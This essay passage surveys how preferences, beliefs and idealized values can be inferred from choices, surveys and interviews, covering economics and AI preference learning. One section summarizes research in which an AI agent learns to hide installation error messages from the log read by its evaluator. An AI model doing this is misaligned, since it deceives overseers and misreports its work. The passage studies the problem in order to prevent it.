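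Manski and Sheshinski also describe how little we can conclude about what free choice would achieve if we know nothing about how people's choices relate to their interests. Suppose treatment A would cure 60 percent of patients and treatment B would cure 50 percent. If patients choose for themselves, anywhere from 10 to 100 percent might recover. In the worst case, the only patients who recover are the 10 percent whom both treatments would cure, because everyone else picks the wrong one. In the best case, every patient would respond to at least one treatment and picks one that works.

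*Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) considers a worker whose AI agent decides how much she earns. The agent's choices may not reflect what she wants, so the paper proposes keeping every account of her welfare that is consistent with her stated preferences, the times she overrode the agent, and audit results. If she would be better off earning less on all of these accounts, an observer can conclude that she would be, even without knowing exactly what she wants.

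### People who do not notice an option

In Masatlioglu's problem, a customer always overlooks the brand she would prefer, so it seems impossible to learn her preferences from her choices. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, shows that an observer can infer preferences in a version of this problem if he knows what makes people overlook things.

In Patel's model, all consumers value a product equally, but each ignores it if its price is above a personal limit. These limits differ, so more people stop noticing the product as its price rises. Suppose a few people always notice it, whatever the price. They all stop buying when the price reaches what the product is worth to them. Because everyone values the product equally, that price is also what it is worth to everyone else. The observer can then calculate exactly how much the people who stopped buying too early lose from a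 price rise.

If nobody is certain to notice the product, the observer can infer only a range. In Patel's example, a proportion $1-p/3$ of people buy at price $p$, so two thirds buy at \$1, one third at \$2 and nobody at \$3. When the price rises from \$1 to \$2, one third of consumers stop buying. If they stopped because they no longer noticed a product worth at least \$3 to them, each loses at least \$2.

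But the same sales figures could also arise if everyone notices the product and people value it at different amounts between \$0 and \$3. In that case, those who stopped buying valued it at between \$1 and \$2, so each loses less than \$1. Averaged over all consumers, the price rise costs 50 cents if people differ in their preferences and at least \$1 if they differ in the limits on their attention.

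Patel proves that whenever a standard model of attentive consumers with varied preferences fits the sales at every price, a model of inattentive consumers with identical preferences fits too. In this standard model, a person's income doesn't affect what she is willing to pay. The observer therefore identifies the welfare loss only because he assumes that everyone has the same preferences. That assumption may be reasonable for batteries, but not for most of what people care about. Patel also finds it philosophically unappealing to use other people's behavior to judge how much a price rise harms one consumer.

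### Mistakes that people make in every frame

All these methods correct a mistake by comparing people who make it with people who don't, or with occasions when it doesn't occur. They can't correct a mistake that everyone makes in every frame the observer has seen, because the observer has no choices free of that mistake to use for comparison.

Goldin and Reck give an example of this involving impatience. Suppose someone can have \$100 now or \$110 next month, and she treats any money she has to wait for as worth only 80 percent of its face value. The \$110 feels like \$88, so she takes the \$100, whichever option is the default. By the consistency principle, she prefers the \$100. If she made the same choice a year in advance, she would have to wait for either sum, so they would feel like \$80 and \$88, and she would pick the \$110. An experimenter would discover this reversal only by varying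 the delay as well as the default.

The same doubt applies to the pension results. Young and poorly paid employees were the least keen to enroll. They may have been especially impatient, in which case their consistent refusals were mistakes. Or they may have expected to leave within two years, before they could keep the firm's contributions. Goldin and Reck favor the second explanation, because the groups keener to enroll were also much more likely to be at the firm two years later. This is good evidence that the refusals made some sense, but impatient people may also change jobs more often, which would produce the same pattern.

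Sometimes an experimenter can expose a mistake that everyone makes by presenting the choice in a new frame. The internet company could tell half of its customers who buys their data, and an employer could show new staff what their savings would be worth in thirty years. If people choose differently once they know, an observer has reason to discard the uninformed choices. Correcting a false belief is the easiest part of idealizing someone.

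The consistency principle is hard to defend for the other parts of idealization. It would imply that a customer who shares her data under both defaults would still want to share it after years of reflection, but the fact that defaults don't change her choice doesn't make that likely. Naik and Reck argue that everyone in this field who uses choices to judge welfare assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that people choose according to their true preferences in at least one frame. If those preferences are a person's idealized values, we need a frame in which she has already finished reflecting, and comparing opt-in forms with opt-out forms brings us no closer to it.

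## Can data separate what people value from what they believe?

To predict what someone would choose if her false beliefs were corrected, an observer has to know how much her current choice depends on what she believes and how much on what she wants. If she turns down a bet on rain, she may think rain is unlikely, or she may have little use for money on a rainy day. Even if she is perfectly rational, her choices generally reveal only the combined effect of her beliefs and wants.

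### One premium, two wives

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) adapts an example from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage. A man paralyzed by a neurological disease may recover within a year. For \$10,000, his wife can buy insurance that pays \$100,000 if he stays paralyzed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. The problem is to infer from this how likely she thinks he is to recover.

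If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers, her indifference means that she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery, because a 0.9 chance of losing \$10,000 balances a 0.1 chance of gaining a net \$90,000. But she might enjoy money far more if he were well enough to share it. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference means that she gives him only a 10 percent chance.

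| | Hopeful wife | Pessimistic wife |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of a dollar if he recovers | 1 | 81 |
| Value of a dollar if he stays paralyzed | 1 | 1 |
| Chance times value, if he recovers | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Chance times value, if he stays paralyzed | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A bet that pays $x$ dollars if the husband recovers and $y$ dollars if he doesn't is worth $0.9x+0.1y$ to the hopeful wife and $8.1x+0.9y$ to the pessimistic one, which is nine times as much. Multiplying every value by nine doesn't change which bet is worth more, so the two wives would make the same choice from any set of bets.

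The same trick works in general. In the framework that Savage published in 1954, a person chooses between *acts*, each of which gives her some consequence in every possible state of the world. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability she gives to state $s$, and $u_s$ is her utility in that state, then an act $f$ is worth $\sum_s\mu(s)u_s(f_s)$ to her. Now take any other probabilities $\tilde\mu$ that give every state some chance, and let

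$$\tilde u_s=\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s.$$

Then $\tilde\mu(s)\tilde u_s=\mu(s)u_s$ in every state, so every act is worth exactly what it was before.

Savage got a unique set of probabilities by assuming that the utility of a consequence is the same in every state. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a tacit convention that Savage's axioms do not imply, so the resulting probabilities need not be what the person believes. Choices that fit constant utility don't show that the person's utility is constant, since the pessimistic wife's choices fit it too. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) makes the same point, and *The shape of incomplete preferences* describes the assumption as arbitrary and untestable. Savage admitted to Aumann that the difficulty was serious, but was "willing to live with it" until someone found a solution.

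An insurance company could accept this too, because it only needs to predict which policies the wife will buy. But suppose we want to know what she would choose if she knew her husband's true chance of recovery, which is 50 percent. The hopeful wife and the pessimistic wife were both willing to pay \$10,000 for the policy, but knowing the truth, the hopeful wife would pay up to \$50,000 and the pessimistic wife only about \$1,220. Someone who had watched the wife make every possible bet and knew her husband's true chances still could not tell whether correcting her belief would make her want the insurance more or less.

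### A bet on something else

Economists have proposed several ways to get more information. One is to ask what the wife would choose if the odds were 50–50. This would separate the two wives, but it relies on hypothetical choices. Another, which Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961, is to study cases where people can influence the outcome, for example by paying for treatment. Tsakas notes that this cannot work for facts that are already settled. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that many sets of probabilities fit and give economic reasons for choosing one. That settles how to use the word "probability", but it doesn't show that the wife believes those numbers.

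Tsakas's own method uses ordinary bets about something related, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the husband has unknowingly entered a trial that gave him a 50 percent chance of getting a new drug instead of a placebo. Given whether he recovers, his wife doesn't care which one he got, so a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases. Bets on the drug that count only if he recovers therefore reveal her true odds that he got it in that case, and bets that count only if he doesn't recover do the same for the other case.

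Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 80 percent if he recovered and 40 percent if he stayed paralyzed. If $q$ is her overall probability that he recovers, then

$$0.8q+0.4(1-q)=0.5,$$

so $q=0.25$. She thinks there is a $0.2\times0.25=0.05$ chance that he got the placebo and will recover. Since the chance of the placebo was 0.5, she gives him a 10 percent chance of recovery if he got it. The placebo does nothing, so this must be what she believed before the trial, and she is the pessimistic wife.

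The method replaces one assumption with several others. The wife must not care about the drug for its own sake, she must accept the 50 percent figure, and she must think that a placebo makes no difference. Her choices could disprove some of these assumptions but could never verify them. The assumptions are still much easier to believe than the claim that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers. The main limitation is that someone has to find a suitable proxy for each belief.

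### When the future matters too

Dynamic choice adds more unknowns. Rawat and Rust find that, without added assumptions, behavior cannot reveal a person's rewards, her beliefs about what her actions lead to and her discount rate all at once. In the food-bank example, with two states and two actions, there are nine unknowns (four rewards, four probabilities and one discount rate), but behavior supplies only two numbers.

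Ruth, who likes being on the food bank's rota, stays 87 percent of the time when she is on it. Her observer took for granted that she knew her requests to join would succeed. Suppose another volunteer, Kate, wrongly believes that the coordinator turns down half of all requests. Each month that she stays on the rota is worth 1.1 to her, and quitting brings a relief worth 1. By her reckoning, being on the rota is worth 11 and being off it is worth 9. The gaps between her better and worse actions are then the same as Ruth's:

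| | Better action | Worse action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the rota | Ask to join: $0.9(0.5\times11+0.5\times9)=9$ | Wait: $0.9\times9=8.1$ | 0.9 |
| On the rota | Stay: $1.1+0.9\times11=11$ | Quit: $1+0.9\times9=9.1$ | 1.9 |

Kate therefore behaves exactly like Ruth. If Kate learned that requests always succeed, she would stay only 75 percent of the time, because quitting would be easier to undo. Ruth has nothing to learn, so she would still stay 87 percent of the time.

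Economists usually deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known. According to Rawat and Rust, this can even identify the discount rate if the rewards also meet certain conditions. But the assumption is awkward when we want to idealize someone, because it rules out false beliefs about probabilities that we might need to correct. An economist who made it about Kate would treat her mistake about the coordinator as part of what she values.

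Researchers can also infer beliefs from known rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win each game they serve. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, researchers can use the direction of the players' serves to infer how they think each direction affects their chances. This requires some restrictions on the form those beliefs can take. Most of life has no agreed scoring system, and where one exists, there is little left to discover about people's values.

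### Asking for probabilities

In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) proposes a more direct solution, asking people what they believe. He illustrates the need for it with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers another player a share of a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they split it as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

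Manski imagines proposers with two possible aims and three possible beliefs. A selfish proposer wants as much money as possible for herself, while a fair one wants the product of the two players' payoffs to be as large as possible. With \$12 to share, they make these offers:

| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50 percent for an offer of nothing to 100 percent at \$6 | \$3 | \$6 |
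| Rises from 0 to 100 percent at \$6 | \$6 | \$6 |
| Rises from 0 to 100 percent at \$12 | \$6 | \$8 |

Four of the six types offer exactly half. If we asked a proposer who offered \$6 what she expected, an answer matching the top row would show that she was fair, and one matching the bottom row would show that she was selfish. If her answer matched the middle row, we couldn't tell which she was, so even perfect knowledge of a person's beliefs doesn't always reveal her values.

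Manski considers it "hopelessly optimistic" to assume rational expectations as a rule. Students who try to predict how much college will raise their earnings face the same problem as labor economists, who have studied it for decades and still disagree. A wrong assumption about students' beliefs can badly distort conclusions about their values. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, an economist who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about money.

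Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked people in surveys for the percent chance that they will lose their job, become victims of crime or die within some period. For people whose beliefs are too vague for a single number, Manski suggests asking for a range. Asking people directly seems to me the most useful remedy for factual beliefs, because it needs neither a special proxy nor a known reward. But it works only if people report their beliefs faithfully, which Manski mostly takes for granted. Comparing their answers with what later happens tests whether the beliefs are accurate, but it can't show whether an inaccurate answer is the kind of honest mistake an idealizer needs to find.

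### Judging what you can't see

People's beliefs also affect what an AI system learns from their judgments. Developers commonly train these systems by asking people to compare pairs of outputs and inferring how good each output is. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what the system did.

In one of their examples, an AI agent tries to install software, and an evaluator judges it by reading a log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the installation fails and the log shows no error, the evaluator may think the agent never attempted it, which she minds less than a failure. Standard training treats her judgment as if it were based on what really happened, so it can teach the agent to hide errors.

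Suppose instead that the designers know exactly what the evaluator believes when she sees each log. They can then interpret her judgments correctly, but they may still be unable to tell what she values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid error messages. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the designers can learn only the average value she places on them, say 5. She might value both at 5, or value a success with nothing hidden at 10 and one with hidden errors at 0, or value them at 0 and 10 respectively. A system that inferred the last pair of values would hide errors even though it modeled her beliefs perfectly.

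Lang and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Let $G$ give the true value of each course of events, and let $\mathbf B$ be a table of the probabilities that the evaluator gives to each course of events after each observation. Another set of values $\tilde G$ produces exactly the same feedback if and only if

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad \mathbf B\,G'=0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and some reward function could produce the totals in $G'$. In the example, $G'$ could add 5 to a success with hidden errors and subtract 5 from an open one. The evaluator thinks they are equally likely, so the changes cancel. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best even if the environment stays the same.

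In four small simulated tests, the standard method never learned the best policy, while a method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account learned it in three. Ambiguity explained the belief-aware method's one failure, but it also remained in one of the successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, although this guarantee weakens as the beliefs get closer to producing ambiguity.

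Nobody can write down a person's probability for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a person's beliefs by the features she thinks are present. For example, an evaluator watching videos of a robot might give 5 points when she thinks it grasped a ball, and 2 when she thinks it grasped the ball and knocked over a cup. If her ratings add up the value of each feature, grasping is worth 5 and knocking over the cup is worth −3. This holds even if the robot never touched the ball, because her ratings depend on what she believed happened. But if she always thought that both things had happened or neither had, we would learn only their combined value. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has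 believed she was seeing.

Lang and Forré also show that a simpler belief model always fits. It has a single feature, "goodness", and the evaluator's rating is how much goodness she believes is there. This model is useless because we would already have to know her values to specify how much goodness is really there. A useful model has to be easier to find than the values, but it need not be exactly right. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity about her values. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but they do not run the experiments.

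This approach modestly idealizes the evaluator's feedback by recovering what she would have said if she had understood what the robot did. It assumes that learning the facts would not change her values.

### An agent somewhere new

Even if we know what an agent wants, its behavior may not reveal what it believes about conditions it has never faced. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that knows exactly how its decisions turn out in a familiar setting. They ask whether an observer who has unlimited data from that setting and knows what the system is trying to maximize can predict what it will do in a different one.

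In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible. Two patients in five naturally have good blood pressure. One of these two does well on A, and both do well on B. Among the other three, one does well on either treatment. B helps three patients in five and A helps two, so the AI chooses B.

Now suppose that all the patients also take a drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the three patients who used to lack it would now respond to either treatment. If the AI believes that two of them would do well on B and none on A, it will stay with B, expecting B to help four patients in five. If it believes that all three would do well on A and none on B, it will switch to A. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done and seen.

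The gap resembles the missing answers in a survey. On the AI's own beliefs, B could help anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of patients in the new setting, and A anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out a decision only if the lowest possible result of some alternative beats its own highest possible result. For an outcome that is either good or bad, and a change that sets some feature to $z$ for everyone, he can rule out A in favor of B if and only if

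$$P_B(\text{good},z)\;>\;P_A(\text{good},z)+1-P_A(z).$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the probabilities under each treatment in the familiar setting. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is $0.2+0.6=0.8$, so he can't rule out A. If nine in ten patients had naturally good blood pressure and responded in the same proportions, the two sides would be 0.9 and 0.55, and he could be sure the AI would not choose A. So an agent's behavior is a better guide to its choices in settings that resemble ones it already knows.

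Bellot and colleagues also prove that an AI's behavior alone cannot reveal whether it believes its decisions are fair or harmful. Whether a treatment harmed a patient depends on how he would have done without it, which no one can observe once he has taken it. People also hold beliefs about what would have happened otherwise, and these can greatly affect what they would want on reflection. For example, someone who learned that her generosity had left a friend worse off might well regret it.

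### Unsure what to value

A person can also be uncertain about her own values. Suppose Nina is about to make a donation. She is 60 percent confident that helping people matters most and 40 percent confident that helping animals does. Each view assigns these values to her two options:

| Donation | If people matter most | If animals matter most | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
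| Animal sanctuary | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |

Omar cares about both and has no uncertainty, so his utility function is the weighted average in the last column. For any outcome $x$, Nina's expected utility and Omar's utility both equal $0.6u_1(x)+0.4u_2(x)$. They both give to the hospital, and they would make the same choices between any other outcomes or gambles. But if reflection showed that animals matter most, Nina would switch to the sanctuary and Omar would not.

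One choice does distinguish Nina from Omar. Suppose an infallible moral advisor offers to tell them which view is right before they donate. The advice would raise the expected value of Nina's donation from 6.8 to $0.6\times10+0.4\times12=10.8$. If the good a donation does is proportional to its size, she should be willing to spend up to 37 percent of the money on the advice. Omar already knows what he wants, so he should pay nothing.

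The test can even tell learning apart from having one's values changed. Suppose Pia has the same values as Omar now, but hearing the advisor would convert her to one view or the other, with the same 60–40 odds. By her present values, the outcome would be worth 6.8 if she became devoted to people and 4.8 if she became devoted to animals, an average of 6.0. She should be willing to give up as much as 12 percent of her donation to avoid the conversation. Nina and Pia would both give to the sanctuary after hearing an advisor who favored animals, but only Nina would have wanted the advice beforehand.

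The test is less reliable with ordinary advisors. If Nina thinks the advisor is right 70 percent of the time, the advice is worth about 13 percent of her donation. At 60 percent it is worth nothing, because she would not switch even if the advisor favored animals, and an observer could not tell her from Omar. She would also pay nothing if one charity were better on both views. And Omar might buy a ticket to hear the advisor because he enjoys philosophy. An observer could check for this by varying the size of the donation, since Nina would pay ten times as much for advice about a donation ten times as large, while Omar's enjoyment would stay the same.

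A version of the wives' problem also remains. Suppose another donor is only 30 percent confident that people matter most. Compared with Nina, she thinks twice as much is at stake if people matter most, and four sevenths as much if animals do. Since $0.3\times2=0.6$ and $0.7\times\tfrac47=0.4$, she makes all the same donations as Nina. She would also pay the same share of her donation for any advice, because its value depends only on these products. We could ask her how confident she is, as Manski would, but no later event will show whether her confidence was justified.

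Paying for moral advice shows only that Nina thinks reflection might change her mind, not which view she would reach. She doesn't know that herself, and if she did, she would have no reason to pay. For identifying idealized values, this is the largest gap in the data.

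## What do text and interviews add to behavior?

An observer could also ask people what they value. That would not help much with Nina, but Ruth would say that she likes being on the food bank's rota, and Jane that she likes joining it. One honest sentence from each would reveal a difference that a lifetime of their choices does not. But answering is also behavior, so to learn from an answer, the observer needs an assumption about how people's values lead to their words, just as he needed one about how values lead to choices.

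The assumption about words is more plausible when something distorts a choice but not what the person says about it. Sam may give in to cake whenever it is within reach, but there is nothing sweet nearby when a colleague asks him whether he wants to eat less of it. People can also express preferences about things they cannot affect. The volunteer who loves sunny days acts exactly like one who doesn't care about the weather, but she can say that she loves them.

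When a person has a reputation to protect, her choices are safer evidence than her words, because she can say she cares about the poor without doing anything for them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares what language models say with what they choose, draws on the finding from economics that people's stated preferences lean toward ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers. A researcher measuring current values would try to remove that lean, but it may help identify idealized values. A smoker's statement that he wants to quit may be better evidence of what he would want on reflection than his smoking is. But people also voice some ideals because their friends admire them, and they might give up those ideals on reflection.

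### A sword or an iPhone

In *normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong works out how much a report can establish in a very simple case. Someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. Suppose she is either fully competent or fully incompetent, in the sense of always doing the opposite of what would serve her. Four explanations then fit what she says:

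| Who she might be | Gift she prefers | What she tries to tell | Would she pull a lever that makes the sword likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | Sword | The truth | Yes |
| Competent liar | iPhone | A lie | No |
| Incompetent liar | Sword | A lie | No |
| Incompetent but honest | iPhone | The truth | Yes |

Armstrong adds the normative assumption that expressions of regret report a person's rewards accurately. This rules out both explanations in which she prefers the iPhone. She could still be an incompetent liar who wants the sword, tries to hide it and fails. If we also see her pull the lever, the only remaining explanation is that she is competent and honest. Without the assumption, seeing her pull the lever would have left two explanations, because an incompetent person who wanted the iPhone would also pull it.

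She might still be competent with levers and incompetent at lying. But that requires a more complicated planner, so a preference for simplicity can count against it, especially if she behaves the same way with many different gifts. That preference alone could do little to rule out Sam's reversed values. It helps more here because the assumption about regret has already fixed which gift she prefers. The observer also learns how she pursues what she wants. If she plans the same way elsewhere, he can use this to interpret choices she never comments on.

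Armstrong's own verdict on the assumption is "kinda". If the gift came from a beloved but formal relative who is standing in the room, we learn very little from the recipient saying she is happy. We could add exceptions for such cases, but a long list of them would complicate the assumption and make simplicity less useful. One of Armstrong's readers described a person who regrets every choice, and whose regrets therefore don't indicate which choices were wrong. Relying on regret alone is also dangerous, since a system might simply try to stop people from feeling it.

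If we asked her which of her regrets are genuine, her answer would be open to the same biases as her other statements, a problem with such questions that Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions*. Her saying "I am telling the truth" is no better evidence than the statement she is vouching for. If we ask other people to label her lies, their labels will reflect their own biases.

People have some way of sorting these cases, which Armstrong tries to describe with three versions of a sale. In the first, a shopper shows anchoring bias by offering more after hearing a high random number. In the second, she offers more to a seller who compliments her than to one who insults her. In the third, she does the same, knowing that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call her behavior in the third version perfectly rational and puts the second somewhere in between. Something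 other than the product changes her offer in each version, but our story about which things matter to people differs. He suggests teaching an AI to recognize the main emotions and stories of this kind before letting it interpret what people say. He accepts that the AI would still be learning from human answers, and that different cultures would tell different stories.

### When two sources are better than one

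Suppose the food-bank volunteer's attendance shows that her two motives, helping and company, have a total strength of 10. Their separate strengths could then be 7 and 3, or 5 and 5. In an interview, she says that helping is 70 percent of the reason she comes. If she is right, the interview alone fits 7 and 3 but also 70 and 30, because people don't speak in the units an observer uses to measure attendance. Only 7 and 3 fit both the attendance and the interview.

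In general, if source 1 yields the data $d_1$ and source 2 yields $d_2$, the identified set is the overlap of the two sets that each source would leave by itself:

$$\{R: f_1(R)=d_1\}\;\cap\;\{R: f_2(R)=d_2\}.$$

The overlap can be far smaller than either set if the sources are ambiguous in different ways. If the overlap is empty, at least one of the assumptions linking values to data is false.

Now suppose that she actually has three motives: helping (strength 4), company (3), and a wish to look generous (3). The wish to look generous also brings her to the food bank, so her attendance still shows a total of 10. It also leads her to describe that part of her motivation as helping, so she still says that helping makes up 70 percent. Her attendance and her description agree perfectly, so an observer who has not thought of the third motive will wrongly conclude that helping has a strength of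 7.

Even if he considers that she may want to look generous, he can't separate that wish from her wish to help, because both sources depend only on the sum of the two. Strengths of 7 and 0, 4 and 3, or 0 and 7 all fit, and a diary that she expects others to read would not narrow this down. He needs a source that the wish to look generous does not affect. If she worked some shifts that nobody would know about, they would show a total of 4, and he could work out that the missing 3 came from wanting to look generous.

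Mistaken beliefs can distort what people do and what they say in the same way. Someone who refuses a vaccine because of a false rumor will also say that she doesn't want it. This is the main difficulty in combining sources to find idealized values. Choices, interview answers and feelings of regret all come from the same person, who has not yet reflected, so anything that reflection would change about her may affect all three.

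### Which part of the choice mattered?

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, they have all been family doctors. If an AI assistant then has to choose for her between a family doctor in a hurry and a specialist who explains things, her past choices support both equally.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether language models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from surface features that accompany them. They showed a model 5, 20 or 40 of the user's past choices. In each one, the user picked an option that paired one value with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm with a formal tone, over an option that paired a different value and feature, such as justice with an informal tone. They then swapped the features and asked the model which option the user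 would pick. In about 105,000 answers from nine models, the predictions followed the value 30 percent of the time and the surface feature 70 percent.

| Condition | Predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| 5 examples | 31% |
| 20 examples | 30% |
| 40 examples | 30% |
| Model reasons step by step first | 25% |
| Model told to follow the underlying value | 33% |

The newest of these models dates from April 2025, and current ones may well do better. But no model could get the answer from the examples alone, so 40 examples helped no more than 5. The experiment measures the assumption each model applies to ambiguous data. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the user will follow the value is not always reasonable, and that a perfect correlation is a deliberate worst case. They also don't show that people would do better at the same task. In one of their checks, people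 predicted the choice that matched the user's value 91 percent of the time, but the researchers had told them what the user valued.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which comparisons between AI responses identify what people would prefer among new ones. Two often fail in practice: the data must include every relevant combination of features, and which responses people judge must be unrelated to what they would prefer. The second fails when people write their own questions. For example, medical experts tend to ask about obscure topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A model trained without information about who is an expert may predict that everyone who asks about those topics likes jargon.

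Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two groups of judges, one looking for helpful answers and the other for harmless ones. In the extreme case, the first group judged only answers to ordinary requests, and the second judged only answers to attempts to provoke harmful behavior. Three reward models predicted each group's preferences on the other group's material with just under 55 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. All three improved as the researchers mixed the two kinds of material.

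Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also ran a test in which truthful responses tended to follow instructions. The stronger this correlation was in the training data, the less accurate the reward models were on responses that broke it. Accuracy fell from 64.5 percent with no correlation to 57.8 percent with a correlation of 0.9. The researchers note that this was an estimation problem, because some responses had only one of the two features, and enough of these would have shown how much each feature counted.

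Sometimes the missing information is about the person's situation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*, and give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose these students are 80 percent of users, and that hearing about the grants is worth −1 to each of them. If it is worth 20 to each of the others, the average value of mentioning the grants is

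$$0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times20=3.2.$$

If it is worth only 2 to them, the average is −0.4. In both cases, 80 percent of users prefer the answer that leaves the grants out, so their comparisons cannot show whether mentioning the grants does more good than harm on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not in general identify how options rank by average value. The standard method instead learns to rank options by how often each beats the others, a voting rule known as the *Borda count*. The two rankings match in some cases, such as when the hidden influences vary independently across options and follow the same bell curve for each.

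The same ambiguity can arise within one person. The volunteer might slightly prefer to stay at home on four days out of five and badly need company on the fifth. An interview has a clear advantage here because she can say how much company matters on the bad days. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people could report the value of each option as a number, a standard statistical method would recover the average. But this requires the further assumption that people use the numbers consistently and don't exaggerate to get their way.

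### Asking for reasons

The patient could clear up the ambiguity about her doctors by adding "because she explained the options". *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on comparisons paired with short reasons like this. These models were much less likely than leading alternatives to mistake an irrelevant feature for the one that mattered, and they could apply the same reasons to new tasks without further comparisons.

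*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method for putting what a model has inferred about people's preferences into plain language so that they can correct it. Their feedback could improve the model's predictions of their choices, and it consistently made them more willing to endorse the model. Endorsement and accuracy are therefore worth measuring separately, particularly in longer interviews, which give people more chances to change their minds.

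Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system that interviews people in this way. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a character gather apples on a simulated farm shared with three other characters, then said whether it was behaving respectfully and why. A language model guessed which features of the behavior they were relying on, suggested others, and asked for their reactions. Each participant then judged 50 scenes. The system predicted these judgments with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for a version that received explained examples but held no conversation. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the accuracies were 65 and 53 percent.

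These samples are small and consist mostly of young people, and the advantage of using words may only be that estimation requires less data. In the second study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own judgments, without text, reached 79 percent. The interview system had used six examples. Words greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but this does not show that they revealed anything that unlimited judgments could not.

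It is also unclear whether the system discovered the participants' idea of respect or helped to create it. Participants relied on 12 different features in total, and only two people used exactly the same set. Several revised their definitions after the system suggested features they had not considered. They judged the test scenes after the conversation, so the accuracy scores apply to definitions the system had helped to form. Blair and colleagues consider this a benefit, because they think people facing an unfamiliar question construct their preferences instead of recalling existing ones. If so, there may have been no earlier definition to identify, and different suggestions might have produced different definitions. Researchers could test this by giving different suggestions to two randomly assigned groups.

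### Which changes make a person wiser?

Most interviews ask people what they value. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also asked 500 Americans which changes in values would be improvements. The sample was representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then asked what the participant would pay attention to in answering, and summarized the replies on a card. Two people who both say they value honesty can get quite different cards, one about admitting the limits of the evidence and the other about being true to oneself. The process produced a card for 97 percent of participants, including people who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion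 is murder".

GPT-4 also wrote short stories about someone who went from living by one card's value to living by another's, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, for example, or balance it against other concerns. If a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old card to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* has 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

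This unusual kind of data is valuable because an idealization procedure has to specify which changes count as improvements, and each arrow records what people think about one change. But each arrow covers only one step, and the people judging it may never have taken that step themselves. To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues chain the arrows using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. This assumes that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. They report that the assumption seems to hold for at least one step and say it needs more research.

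The chaining did give weight to experience in one case. A card called "Informed Autonomy" came from a woman who had considered having an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a plain vote count.

Of the 500 participants, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as wisest. This endorsement is some evidence that a card isn't badly wrong, since most people would reject a card that stated the opposite of what they believed. It is weaker evidence that the card describes what guided them before the interview, because they might have endorsed a different interviewer's card just as strongly. It also does not show that they would keep the value after thinking for longer than 15 minutes, the median time for the whole process.

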